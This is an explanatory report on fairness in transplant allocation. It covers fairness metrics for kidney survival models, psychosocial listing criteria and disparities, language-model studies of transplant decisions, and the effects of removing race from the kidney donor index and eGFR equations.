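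The most detailed recent test in kidney transplantation used demographic parity. Most deceased donors provide two kidneys for two people, so researchers can compare how long each lasts. Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants*, found 11,952 American pairs in which it was clear which kidney had lasted longer. They tested how often five survival models, all with race as an input, picked the right recipient. Each model was right about 60% of the time, which would add roughly two years of kidney function per transplant compared with tossing a coin. (The current system doesn't toss coins, so the real gain would probably be smaller.)

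A coin toss would select every group 50% of the time. The models selected Black recipients about 30% of the time, white recipients about 64% and Asian recipients between 63% and 75%. Matsuura and colleagues chose demographic parity because it is easy to understand, has an obvious baseline in the coin toss and directly measures who would get a kidney. Demographic parity can't show how much of the gap reflects real differences in how long the kidneys lasted.

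Another of the study's results gives a rough answer. The team tried a rule that used only race, preferring Asian, then Hispanic, then white, then Black recipients. It was right in 55.3% of pairs, or 5.3 more in every 100 than a coin toss. Every 100 pairs included about 78 Black recipients, so 39 would have received the longer-lasting kidney if they had done so half the time. Even if all 5.3 extra correct picks came from pairs where a Black recipient had the shorter-lasting kidney, that number would fall only to about 34, or 43% of those 78. A perfect predictor would therefore have selected Black recipients at least 43% of the time, not 30%.

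The models exaggerate the difference because they have to pick one person from each pair. If Black recipients have the longer-lasting kidney in 42% of mixed pairs, a model given only race will pick the other person every time, and Black recipients will get none of the kidneys. Better information about individuals would reduce this effect. The choice of model might also reduce it. DeepHit and DeepSurv, two neural networks, were equally accurate, but DeepHit's selections were closer to parity.

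In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Some patients are highly sensitized, which means their antibodies rule out most donors. In *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, Zhang, Dai and Li (2025) started from calibration and proposed that among patients with the same level of sensitization, the chance of a match should not depend on race or sex. They rejected equal overall match rates because pregnancy makes women more likely to be highly sensitized. Equalizing the rates for men and women would require matching extra highly sensitized women, which could leave highly sensitized men worse off.

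Like calibration, the criterion compares groups among people with the same score. In substance, though, it is closer to demographic parity within each level of sensitization, because it equalizes the chances of getting a match and doesn't test whether predictions are correct. It also involves a judgement about which differences are acceptable, since it allows unequal chances due to sensitization but not those due to blood type, which also varies by race. In simulations with 80 white and 20 non-white patients, a strict version of the rule reduced the total benefit by 6.3% and a looser one by 0.7%. In large exchanges, the theoretical loss is close to zero under realistic conditions, because the swaps can usually be arranged in many other ways.

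Tests of language models have mostly measured each group's share of the selections. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave three models, all since superseded, a list of 15 compatible candidates for each of 20 kidneys. White people made up 41% of the candidates. When the lists left out blood type, height and weight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a white candidate 16% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 47%. When the lists included them, the figures were 40% for both Claude and GPT-4o and 27% for Gemini.

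The instability is more worrying than any one of these numbers, because everyone on the lists was already compatible. But the researchers repeated the choice 15 times for each kidney, so the 300 choices come from only 20 lists, and one strong candidate could move a group's share by five percentage points. Group shares also don't show whether the models preferred an ethnic group or the people who had waited longest. Murray and colleagues also had the models rank all 15 candidates, which showed differences further down the list that weren't visible in the top choices.

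The public may prefer equalized odds or calibration to demographic parity. Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, recruited 85 people online to rate a tool that helps American surgeons decide whether to accept a kidney offer. They fitted a model to the ratings to estimate how much weight people gave to each idea of fairness. For race, a version of equalized odds received 44% of the weight, a version of calibration 42% and demographic parity 14%. This evidence is weak because nobody asked the participants about these ideas directly. The study also used the surgeon's decision as the true outcome, so it would have treated a biased decision as correct.

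### Do unequal rates show unfairness?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that differences in error rates reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. In the 900-organ example, every candidate at 0.8 gets an organ and no candidate at 0.4 does, whatever their group. The rates of 75% and 46% differ only because group A has more candidates at 0.8. If those 600 candidates in group A had a chance of 0.95 instead, the same people would get organs, but group A's rate would rise from 75% to 78%. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. The rates depend on people far from the cut-off, while unfair treatment would show up among people close to it.

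Coots and colleagues apply the argument to lung cancer. If doctors screened everyone whose estimated risk is above 2%, they would miss 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian people, 13% of white people and 10% of Black people. Equalizing these rates at about 15% would mean lowering the cut-off to 1.1% for Hispanic people and raising it to 2.3% for Black people. Some Hispanic people would then have scans that are more likely to harm than help them, and some Black people would miss scans they need. Coots and colleagues conclude that equalizing error rates can hurt every group.

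That conclusion only partly applies to transplants. Almost everyone on the list would benefit from an organ, so equalizing the rates hurts some people in group A but also helps some in group B. The lower total benefit is still a reason not to equalize, but if only the total mattered, there would be no need to consider fairness between groups.

The distributions may themselves be the result of injustice. Dale and colleagues note that race is associated with transplant outcomes, but that it is unclear whether the reason is physiology or past and continuing mistreatment. If group B has fewer strong candidates because doctors referred its members late, a rule that favours strong candidates harms those patients again by reducing their chance of a transplant.

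The late referrals are a good reason not to treat the ranking as neutral, but they are a weaker argument for equal opportunity than they seem. Suppose that without them, group B would have had 640 patients whose transplants would succeed, like group A. Equal opportunity gives organs to 57% of the 520 who are left and doesn't count the 120 whose chances the delay ruined. Hardt and colleagues also prove that no test based only on predictions, outcomes and group membership can distinguish between situations with different causes, so the rates can't show whether there was a delay.

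Poor measurement is the other possible explanation, and its remedy is clearer. Imagine two groups, C and D, each with 1,000 candidates of whom 600 would have a successful transplant. Group C has good records, which separate 500 candidates at 0.8 from 500 at 0.4. Group D has poor records, so the model gives everyone 0.6. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the outcome rates are equal. If the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates get organs, 500 people in each group receive one, but they include 67% of the would-be successes in group C and only 50% in group D. In total, 700 transplants succeed.

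Using different cut-offs to equalize the rates would bring both to 57% and reduce the number of successful transplants to 686. If better records could separate group D's candidates as well as they separate group C's, both rates would be 67% and 800 transplants would succeed. Real records would rarely improve that much, and some missing information may be impossible to recover by the time a patient needs an organ.

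## Where do social criteria enter transplant decisions, and whom do they exclude?

Transplant allocation rules apply only to people on the waiting list. To get onto it, a patient needs a doctor to refer her, a transplant centre to evaluate her and a committee to accept her. Money, family and transport can affect each of these steps, and people make most of the decisions without a formula. But a model trained on past listings learns the committees' preferences.

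### From the dialysis clinic to the offer of a kidney

In the United States, 38% of white people with kidney failure have a transplant, compared with 23% of Black people. *Inequality through the pipeline* (Plantinga, 2024) gives these figures and describes the route to a transplant as a pipeline that can lose patients at many points.

Suppose the 52-year-old woman on dialysis, who has Medicaid and a part-time job, wants a new kidney. Her clinic must tell her about transplantation and refer her. She then has to take time off work for a series of appointments and arrange transport to them. The review *Intersectional race and gender disparities in kidney transplant access* identifies further obstacles in the cost of anti-rejection drugs and the need for constant care after the operation. It also notes that women and people from racial minorities are less likely to have adequate insurance, and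 that doctors may see them as less suitable for a transplant.

The centre examines her health and insurance and carries out a psychosocial evaluation, which covers her support at home, substance use, mental health and adherence (how well she keeps to her treatment). Someone will ask who can drive her to appointments, help with her medication and watch for symptoms. The two dialysis sessions she missed will probably come up as a sign of poor adherence, even though she missed one because her lift fell through.

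A selection committee then decides whether to list her. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, leaves this decision to each hospital. OPTN's *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021), a paper by its ethics committee, says that social support requirements vary a lot between hospitals, many of which want several people to be available for long periods. One hospital might therefore list a patient whom another has turned down.

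In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the liver specialist Marina Serper gives two reasons why centres differ. One bad result hurts a small programme's published record more, so small programmes avoid patients they consider risky. Centres with competitors nearby may also choose differently from those that dominate their region. Serper points out that hospitals must report what happens to patients on the waiting list, but not whom they kept off it. There is little national information on how many people hospitals refuse for psychosocial reasons.

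Even a patient on the waiting list may not get a kidney. Her centre can decline an offer on her behalf, and if it accepts, she has to get to the hospital quickly.

### A score for psychosocial risk

Many American centres use the Stanford Integrated Psychosocial Assessment for Transplantation, or SIPAT. A clinician rates the patient on 18 items in four areas: readiness for treatment, social support, mental health, and lifestyle and substance use. A higher total means more risk. *A scoping review of the Stanford Integrated Psychosocial Assessment for Transplantation (SIPAT)* (Olivero, Miniotti and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies of its use in liver candidates. Researchers often treated a score of 21 or more as elevated risk, but the cut-offs varied. Serper says many items are open to interpretation and the score does not resolve implicit bias.

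Patients with higher SIPAT scores are less likely to be listed for a transplant, although the score is far from decisive. Among 2,762 liver patients studied by Sun and colleagues, the median score was 14 (interquartile range 8 to 21) for those who were listed and 17 (10 to 26) for those who were not. Perry and colleagues found that patients with Medicaid had more than three times the odds of exclusion for psychosocial reasons, mostly because of their scores for readiness and social support. Insurance can be a proxy for race, so SIPAT scores may also carry information about race.

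Deutsch-Link, Nephew and colleagues (2022), in *Race Inequity in Liver Transplant Waitlisting*, looked at this directly in 1,357 patients, of whom 52% got onto the list. Black patients had 1.84 times the odds of a refusal for psychosocial reasons, and Hispanic patients 2.35 times. The team then adjusted for education, insurance, age, gender and the SIPAT scores. The figure for Black patients fell to 1.38, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 2.39, so it was no longer statistically significant. For Hispanic patients it remained about twice as high. (The abstract gives 2.07 with an interval from 1.34 to 5.60. An odds ratio normally sits nearer the middle of its interval on a log scale, so one of these numbers may be a misprint.)

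The result for Black patients is weak evidence that race had no independent effect, because the interval also includes odds more than twice as high. The adjustment also assumes the SIPAT scores are unbiased. If clinicians scored Black patients more harshly than white patients in the same circumstances, adjusting for the scores would hide that bias.

Some of the same researchers later studied 2,271 liver transplant candidates in *Racial and ethnic disparities in psychosocial evaluation and liver transplant waitlisting* (2023). Race was not significantly associated with being waitlisted overall or with being refused for medical reasons. Serper told Penn LDI that Black patients were more likely than white patients to have Medicaid, to have less education and to live in areas with poorer community health. Serper notes that the centre was large and diverse and had put resources into equity, and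 expects bigger disparities elsewhere.

A transplant committee can list Black and white candidates at the same rate and still refuse more Black candidates for psychosocial reasons. Suppose it considers 100 candidates from each group and lists 50. Among those it refuses, 20 Black candidates and 12 white candidates could be refused for psychosocial reasons, and the rest for medical reasons. An audit of listing rates would miss this difference, even if some of the 20 Black candidates would have done well with a new liver.

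One study that compared the scores themselves, *Disparities in liver transplant waitlist characteristics and outcomes*, found no significant difference between Hispanic and non-Hispanic candidates.

### What a language model found in the notes

Much of a psychosocial evaluation exists only as free text, which makes it hard to study in thousands of patients. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* (Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to extract information from the notes on 4,331 patients whom the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) evaluated for a liver transplant between 2012 and 2023. Of these patients, 3,704 had complete records. The information covered 23 factors, including whether the patient had a caregiver, stable housing, transport, a history of substance use and a good understanding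 of the disease.

Social workers and a transplant doctor answered the same questions as the model for a random sample of 101 patients. The model's answers matched theirs 86% of the time on average, from 70% for the patient's understanding of the disease to 98% for unstable housing. If few patients had unstable housing, a model that always answered "no" would also have done well on that question. The check also can't show whether the notes are accurate, and a social worker may have misjudged the patient.

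Several factors varied by race, so they could act as proxies for it. The notes on Indigenous and Pacific Islander patients mentioned transport needs more than twice as often as average, and past non-adherence 86% more often. In a larger sample that included patients with incomplete records, Black patients were 70% more likely than average to have little knowledge of the transplant process. Women were 38% more likely to have no identified primary caregiver.

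The team then tested how much these factors helped to predict the hospital's decisions. It trained a model on 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 741. Including the 23 factors raised the AUC for predicting who would get onto the list from 0.616 to 0.717.

Social circumstances seem to have mattered even after a patient passed the psychosocial evaluation. Among patients who passed, social factors alone predicted listing with an AUC of 0.641, compared with 0.589 for clinical factors alone, although the confidence intervals overlap. Social factors had a much larger effect on predictions of the evaluation's recommendation, raising the AUC from 0.494 to 0.876. But 93% of patients were recommended, some provisionally, so the test included only about 50 who were not.

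A separate regression estimated the association of each factor with listing when the others were held constant. Current alcohol use was associated with a chance of listing 14 percentage points lower, concerns about the caregiver with one 8 points lower, and past trauma with one 7 points lower. Liver cancer was associated with a chance 12 points higher. Few people would defend refusing someone a liver because of past trauma, so it may be a proxy for something else that worried the committee.

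Committees may also tolerate more of these risks in sicker patients. *Higher Medical Urgency Is Associated With Greater Psychosocial Risk Tolerance* (2026) also used a language model, extracting 23 factors from the records of 2,959 listed liver patients. More urgent patients tended to be listed with more psychosocial risk. A patient without a caregiver might therefore have to become sicker before a committee would accept her.

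Robitschek and colleagues say they built their model to understand the decisions, not to reproduce them. *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation* describes an experiment in which Hasjim and colleagues simulated a committee by having a language model play a surgeon, a liver specialist, a cardiologist and a social worker. The model correctly identified reasons against a transplant in 98.4% of cases but failed to identify some important risks, such as a lack of social support. Missing such risks might let in some patients whom a human committee would turn away, but it would also leave the hospital unaware of who needed help.

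### What it means to explain a gap

Robitschek and colleagues also asked how much of the racial differences in listing came from differences in patients' recorded circumstances. They used the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' average outcomes into a part explained by differences in the groups' measured characteristics and an unexplained remainder.

Here is an invented example with one characteristic, having a caregiver.

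| Patients | Share with a caregiver | Listed, with a caregiver | Listed, without one | Listed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 90% | 50% | 86% |
| Black | 60% | 80% | 40% | 64% |

The gap is 22 percentage points. Within each group, having a caregiver raises the chance of listing by 40 points, and the share of patients with a caregiver differs by 30 points. So:

explained part = (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.40 = 0.12

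unexplained part = 0.22 − 0.12 = 0.10

If Black patients had caregivers as often as white patients, the gap would shrink by 12 points. The other 10 points are the difference between Black and white patients with the same caregiver status. The split can depend on which group's figures the analyst uses. If a caregiver raised Black patients' chances by only 20 points, an analyst using that figure would attribute 6 points of the gap to the difference in caregiver rates.

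When there are many characteristics, the analyst fits a regression in each group and adds up the explained parts. The full results are in an earlier version of the UCSF paper (Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues, 2024).

| Comparison | Gap in listing | Explained by liver health | Explained by the 23 factors | Explained by everything measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian patients and all others | 4.6 points higher | 36.8% | 42.6% | 94.6% |
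| Patients with no reported race and all others | 15.6 points lower | 8.6% | 3.6% | 10.8% |

The last column also includes age, body-mass index and the year of evaluation. The published version reports the same shares for liver health, the 23 factors and everything combined. According to its abstract, social and psychosocial factors explained 42.6% of "racial disparities in listing decisions for Asian patients". This disparity favored Asian patients, whom the hospital listed more often. The same factors explained very little of the much larger disadvantage of patients whose race was unknown or undisclosed.

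Neither version of the study estimates how much of any Black–white gap comes from social criteria, at UCSF or elsewhere. Black patients made up only 4% of the main sample, or about 150 people.

A racial gap in listing can be unfair even if a social criterion explains all of it. Suppose the committee in the example refused everybody without a caregiver and accepted everybody else. It would list 90% of white patients and 60% of Black patients, and the method would explain the whole 30-point gap. To judge whether the rule was fair, we would need to know whether people without caregivers do worse after a transplant and whether the hospital could have provided the help they lacked. If relatives couldn't act as caregivers because they would lose their wages, the rule would in effect exclude patients for lack of money.

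If social workers were quicker to record concerns about Black patients' caregivers, that bias would appear in the data as a measured difference and would also count as an explanation for the gap. Robitschek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell real differences in circumstances from differences in how staff documented them. An unexplained gap could come from discrimination or from an illness that nobody measured.

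### Do social circumstances account for the gap in kidney listing?

Kidney researchers have more data on Black patients. *Does Racial Disparity in Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Persist* followed 1,055 people who came for a transplant evaluation between 2010 and 2012. Soon after the first appointment, researchers interviewed them by telephone to collect details that medical records often lack, such as social support and knowledge of transplantation. Lower income, public insurance and more illnesses reduced the chance of getting onto the list, while social support and knowledge increased it. After adjustment for medical and social factors, Black patients were still 25% less likely than white patients to get onto the list (confidence interval 4% to 40%).

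Karly Murphy and colleagues at Johns Hopkins estimated how much of the gap social circumstances account for. HealthDay reports that they studied 3,013 patients who had started the transplant process. Before the team took account of socioeconomic status and other illnesses, Black patients' chance of listing was 0.76 times that of white patients. Afterwards it was 0.90. The two together therefore accounted for 58% of the gap:

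(0.90 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.58

Considered separately, socioeconomic status accounted for 36% of the gap and other illnesses for 44%. These add up to more than 58% because poorer patients also tend to be sicker. If poverty caused some of the illness, calling the share explained by illness medical would understate the role of money.

National figures can show Black patients joining the transplant waiting list at higher or lower rates than white patients, depending on whom researchers count. In *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise*, 20.5% of Black patients and 16.1% of white patients joined the list within five years of starting dialysis, but after adjustment the rate was 13% lower for Black patients. Age is a likely reason for the reversal, since Black patients tend to develop kidney failure younger and centres list younger people more readily. This study left out people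 who had joined the list before their kidneys failed. *Race, Age, and Kidney Transplant Waitlisting Among Patients Receiving Incident Dialysis* included them and found a rate 14% lower for Black patients both before and after adjustment.

Some centres accept Black and white patients at similar rates. *Examining Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplant Listing* covers about 1,000 people evaluated at one centre, 60% of them Black. The centre accepted 47% of the Black patients and 44% of the white patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It accepted 48% of patients with excellent social support, but only five of the 32 with limited support. The similar rates by race are reassuring about that committee's treatment of Black patients as a group, but the comparison does not adjust for age or illness and excludes patients who were never evaluated.

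The meta-analysis *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure* found that, across seven studies, Black patients' odds of being listed were 20% lower than white patients'. Together, the kidney studies suggest that social circumstances account for a substantial part of the gap but usually not all of it. The rest may reflect circumstances the studies didn't capture, since researchers can't tell much about savings from an income bracket and may not learn from an interview whether a patient's dialysis clinic was slow to refer them. But committees may also judge Black patients differently from white patients with the same income and support, and these studies can't rule that out.

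### From the list to a transplant

After listing, the pattern depends on where the kidney comes from. *Individual-level social determinants of health and disparities in access to kidney transplant* (Mupfudze, Martinez and colleagues, 2024) linked the national records of 27,531 candidates who joined the list in 2020 to commercial data on income, evictions, bankruptcies and criminal records. The table shows the share of each group that received a kidney within three years.

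| Candidates | From a living donor | From a deceased donor | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Black | 6% | 37% | 43% |

After adjustment for medical and social factors, Black candidates received kidneys from living donors at less than half the rate of white candidates, but kidneys from deceased donors at a rate 22% higher. The pattern was similar for income. Compared with people earning under $30,000 a year, those earning at least $120,000 were two and a half times as likely to get a kidney from a living donor and 40% less likely to get one from a deceased donor. Candidates usually have to find a living donor among people they know, and the donor has to be healthy and able to take time off work.

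Hannah Wesselman and colleagues also found the gap mainly in living donation. They followed 1,056 patients referred between 2010 and 2012. Physician's Weekly reports that, after adjustment for social determinants, Black patients were about half as likely to receive a kidney from a living donor, but there was no significant difference for kidneys from deceased donors.

These figures are only indirect evidence of whether surgeons accept organ offers equally often for Black and white patients, because the number of transplants also depends on how many offers patients get. Time on dialysis counts towards priority for a kidney, so a group that has spent longer on dialysis may get more offers. Surgeons could then decline a larger share of the offers for Black patients without Black patients having a lower transplant rate than white patients. To detect this, researchers would have to compare decisions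 on individual offers for similar patients and similar organs.

### Should support and adherence count?

Supporters of psychosocial criteria argue that a patient who stops taking anti-rejection drugs can lose an organ that someone else on the list could have used. Some evidence supports this. In one of the liver studies that Olivero and colleagues reviewed, patients with a SIPAT score of at least 21 had nearly three times the odds of not taking their drugs as prescribed after the transplant. But Becker and colleagues found no significant association between SIPAT scores and adherence or rejection in 182 recipients.

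The evidence on survival is weaker. The review *Psychosocial assessment tools for use before transplantation* includes a study by Maldonado and colleagues that found no association between SIPAT scores and deaths after a transplant. Of three studies that looked at rejection or graft failure, only one found a link, and only for the readiness part of the score. Scores of at least 21 predicted a return to drinking after a liver transplant, but the estimated increase in risk ranged from 36% to thirtyfold.

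These studies may miss real effects because they include only people whom a committee had accepted. A patient with a bad score who still got an organ probably had something else in their favour. According to OPTN's ethics paper, social support has mostly been associated with better quality of life after a transplant, and the evidence linking it to patient or graft survival is limited, possibly because of this kind of selection.

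In a national survey by Keren Ladin and colleagues, most transplant providers were concerned that social support requirements disproportionately affect poorer patients. The American Society of Transplantation told OPTN that centres use non-medical criteria based on limited data to reject difficult patients, who are more likely to be poor, socially isolated or from a minority. The Society for Transplant Social Workers cited international kidney guidelines, which report little evidence for treating a lack of support as an absolute bar but still recommend that patients who can't care for themselves have support in place before the operation.

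That seems a reasonable distinction. A patient who needs help with her medication does need someone to provide it, but it doesn't have to be a relative. Requiring a family caregiver excludes people whose relatives can't afford to stop working, including some whom a paid carer could help. The OPTN paper similarly recommends looking at what the patient will actually need:

- Access to a transplant should not depend on having social support or relationships. Centres should assess whether the patient can get to appointments and manage their medication, and should offer help if not.
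- Centres should consider a consistent, documented history of non-adherence, but also whether transport, insecure work or lack of money caused it.
- Substance use can count if it is continuing, untreated and likely to harm the result. A past problem that the patient has dealt with should not disqualify them by itself.

The previous version, from 2015, said less about the reasons for non-adherence and advised centres to be very cautious about patients with a serious record of it. Both versions are guidance, and the centres make the decisions. Several commenters on the 2021 draft wanted a standard scoring system. The committee agreed that one might make evaluations more consistent, but said researchers first needed to establish which factors best predict the outcome.

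For the woman on dialysis, the advice would mean asking why she missed two sessions and helping to arrange transport. Serper says this kind of help can improve adherence, and cites a trial that was still under way at the time of the interview. The advice would help her less if she couldn't afford the transplant, because the paper leaves out financial criteria. It does so on the grounds that they use objective thresholds and depend largely on insurance, but an objective threshold can exclude poor patients just as effectively as a social worker's judgement.

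## What happened when race was removed from kidney and lung formulas?

Several formulas affect a kidney patient's chances of getting a transplant, although selection committees mostly work without formulas. One estimates how well the patient's kidneys work, which determines when her waiting time can begin. Another predicts how long she would live with a new kidney, and a third rates the donor kidney that a surgeon is considering for her. The first and third once included race, as did the equations that doctors use to interpret lung tests. Comparing the old and new versions gives some idea of how much racial information the remaining variables carry.

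### The donor kidney index

The Kidney Donor Risk Index, or KDRI, estimates the risk that a deceased donor's kidney will fail, relative to a kidney from a healthy 40-year-old. It adds up points for the donor's characteristics and uses the total as a power of e (about 2.718):

KDRI = e^(total points)

The original kidney donor index, from 2009, added 0.18 points if the donor was Black. This raised the estimated risk by 20% (e^0.18 ≈ 1.20), regardless of the donor's other characteristics. No other racial category changed the result, according to *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* (Poff, 2024), a briefing for the board of the US transplant network.

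The allocation system converts the KDRI into a percentile, the KDPI, which compares the donor with all of the previous year's donors. A KDPI of 90% means that the donor's estimated risk is higher than that of 90% of those donors. Many donors have similar scores, so a modest change in risk can change the percentile considerably. In a table of 2022 donors in OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2024), raising the KDRI by 20%, from 1.38 to 1.66, moves a donor from the 50th percentile to about the 68th.

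The most important KDPI cut-off is 85%. Patients must agree in writing before they can be offered kidneys above it, and surgeons turn most of these kidneys down. Between March 2021 and March 2023, 71% of the kidneys above 85% that surgeons removed for transplant went unused, compared with 26% of all kidneys removed. In Poff's example of two donors who differed only in race, the Black donor's KDPI was 13 points higher, enough to put the kidney in the worst category.

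The network's Minority Affairs Committee decided to refit the whole formula rather than just delete the race points. Refitting allows the other weights to change, so an input such as high blood pressure, like insurance in the invented clinic, could take over some of the effect of race.

When race was removed from the kidney donor risk index, the remaining variables took on little of its weight, so they were poor proxies for whatever the race coefficient stood for. Miller, Poff and colleagues (2025), in *Updating the kidney donor risk index*, refitted the formula on 50,769 transplants from 2018 to 2021. With race in the model, its coefficient was still 0.15, equivalent to a 16% higher risk. They then removed race, along with the donor's hepatitis C status, which no longer predicted graft failure because new drugs can cure the infection. None of the weights on the donor's other characteristics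 changed by as much as 10%. High blood pressure, for example, has a weight of 0.11 in the new formula, so it can have picked up only about 0.01 of the 0.15.

Removing race had a much larger effect on the rating of Black donors' kidneys. Miller, Lyden and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of removing race from the calculation of the kidney donor profile*, fitted the formula with and without race to 69,244 transplants from 1995 to 2005, then applied both versions to 72,926 recent donors. The share of Black donors whose kidneys scored above the 85% cut-off fell from 31.09% to 17.75%, compared with 15.68% of other donors. The formula's predictive ability barely changed.

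If the other weights changed as little in this study as in the later one, the remaining gap of two percentage points probably reflects differences in the donors' recorded health and age. Whether the gap is a bias depends on whether those kidneys actually fail more often.

The gap disappeared under the formula now in use. Booker (2025) applied the old and new formulas to the same donors from the first six months after the change. This monitoring report, *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus*, has the same title as Poff's briefing. The percentages below come from its counts.

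| Donors | Number | Above 85%, old formula | Above 85%, new formula | Best 20%, old formula | Best 20%, new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,043 | 29.0% | 16.8% | 10.5% | 21.5% |
| White | 5,292 | 16.1% | 18.0% | 16.8% | 15.7% |
| Hispanic | 1,139 | 13.5% | 16.1% | 25.5% | 22.9% |

Black donors are now slightly less likely than white donors to be in the worst KDPI category and more likely to be in the best. This is partly because the new formula omits race, but it also omits hepatitis C and gives more weight to diabetes and to donation after the heart has stopped. Because the KDPI is a ranking, improving the position of some kidneys worsens the position of others.

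It is less clear that the new ratings are right for Black donors. The race coefficient of 0.15 was still present in the recent data, and the other variables did not account for it. OPTN's guide gives kidneys with a KDPI of 50% a 76% chance of still working after five years. If a Black donor's kidney with that KDPI has a 16% higher risk of failure at any moment than the formula assumes, its chance is about 73%.

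An error of three points for a group that supplies 13% of transplanted kidneys would hardly affect a measure of overall accuracy. The formula is a weak predictor, with a C-index of about 0.60 whether or not it includes race. Miller and colleagues also checked calibration in separate groups of donors and found no evidence that removing race and hepatitis C made calibration substantially worse. However, they found that the formula tends to overestimate the risk of the worst-rated kidneys, which may lead surgeons to turn down kidneys that would have worked.

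A gene called APOL1 may explain the race coefficient of 0.15. Some variants of it raise the risk of kidney disease, and Poff says 13% of African Americans have them. If these donors accounted for the entire 16% excess, their kidneys would fail at about 2.2 times the usual rate (1 + 0.16/0.13), and other Black donors' kidneys would fail at the usual rate. A race coefficient would then overstate the risk for 87% of Black donors and badly understate it for the rest. Deleting the coefficient would correct the first error but make the second slightly worse, while a genetic test could correct both. In February 2023, the committee decided there was not yet enough evidence to add the gene to the formula. A large study of the gene was due to finish in autumn 2025.

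The new formula's effect on transplants has been modest so far. In its first six months, the share of Black donors' kidneys that went unused fell from 31.5% to 29.0%, a difference of about 50 kidneys, which could be due to chance. For white donors the share rose from 29.7% to 30.3%, and the overall rate hardly changed. Booker found no significant change in how often Black candidates received transplants. A better rating for Black donors' kidneys doesn't give Black candidates priority, and about half of these kidneys go to recipients of other races.

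The formula has been in use since 31 October 2024. In June 2026, OPTN's online calculator still described the removal of race and hepatitis C. None of the formula's eight inputs is a social determinant. They are the donor's age, height, weight, and level of creatinine (a waste product in the blood), and whether the donor had high blood pressure, had diabetes, died of a stroke, or donated after their heart had stopped.

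### Waiting time lost to a coefficient

An adult's waiting time for a kidney transplant can start before dialysis, once the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) falls to 20. The eGFR estimates how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories usually calculate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, which healthy kidneys remove. A high level suggests that the kidneys are failing. The older equations also raised the estimate for Black patients, because Black participants in the studies used to develop them had more creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function.

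The widely used 2009 equation raised the estimate by roughly 16% for Black patients. With a 16% increase, a Black patient whose unadjusted eGFR was 20 would get a result of 23.2, too high to start her waiting time. She would have to wait until her unadjusted eGFR fell to 17.2, which the adjustment would raise to 20. If her eGFR fell by two units a year, that would take 1.4 years. A white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result would accumulate waiting time throughout.

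OPTN banned race-based equations from July 2022. In January 2023, it told hospitals to search the records of Black candidates already on their lists and correct their waiting times. According to the national registry of transplant recipients (SRTR, 2024), the hospital had to document a past test on which the patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then started from the date of that test.

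The American Kidney Fund, a patient charity, reports that Craig Merritt learned in 2023 that the correction would credit him with four more years of waiting time for a transplant. He received a new kidney a few days later.

A March 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues measured the overall effect. HealthDay reports that the study covered 181,314 candidates, 31.1% of them Black, and that 21,119 people were credited with extra waiting time between January 2023 and June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, which is substantial given that the average wait for a kidney is three to five years (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

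The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Candidates benefited whether or not they had started dialysis.

The study was not a randomised trial, so something else could have raised Black patients' transplant rate at the same time. HCPLive (2026) reports that transplants from living donors, which do not depend on waiting time, did not change significantly. This secondary result makes another cause less likely, because a general improvement in Black patients' access to transplants might have raised living-donor transplants as well. The *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* also found that Black adults had the largest increase in deceased-donor transplants of any racial or ethnic group in 2023.

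The wire reporter Lapid notes that transplant rates for other candidates did not change significantly. Some of them may still have waited longer. Other candidates outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one, so if all the extra kidneys for Black candidates had come from them, their rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, which is harder to detect. A rise in the total number of transplants could also have hidden the loss.

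Many Black patients got no extra waiting time from the correction. Jesse Schold found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the year after the policy began, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Some of the others had probably lost no time, for instance because their kidneys failed suddenly. But the rule required an old blood test as evidence. A patient who first saw a kidney doctor in the week she started dialysis might have lost a year or more because of the race coefficient and have no record to prove it. People who could afford regular care were more likely to have the evidence, so whether patients benefited from this remedy for racial bias depended partly on insurance and money.

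The correction also did not help people who had died or left the list before 2023, or those who had never been referred.

Equations without race can still produce racial differences in waiting time. UCSF's *For Black Patients, Nixing ‘Race Adjustment’ May Improve Kidney Transplant Odds* (2022) describes how Elaine Ku and colleagues compared two new equations that don't use race. One uses creatinine, and the other adds cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter out. Black and white patients still differed in how much waiting time they could build up before dialysis when the combined equation was used, but there was no significant difference with creatinine alone.

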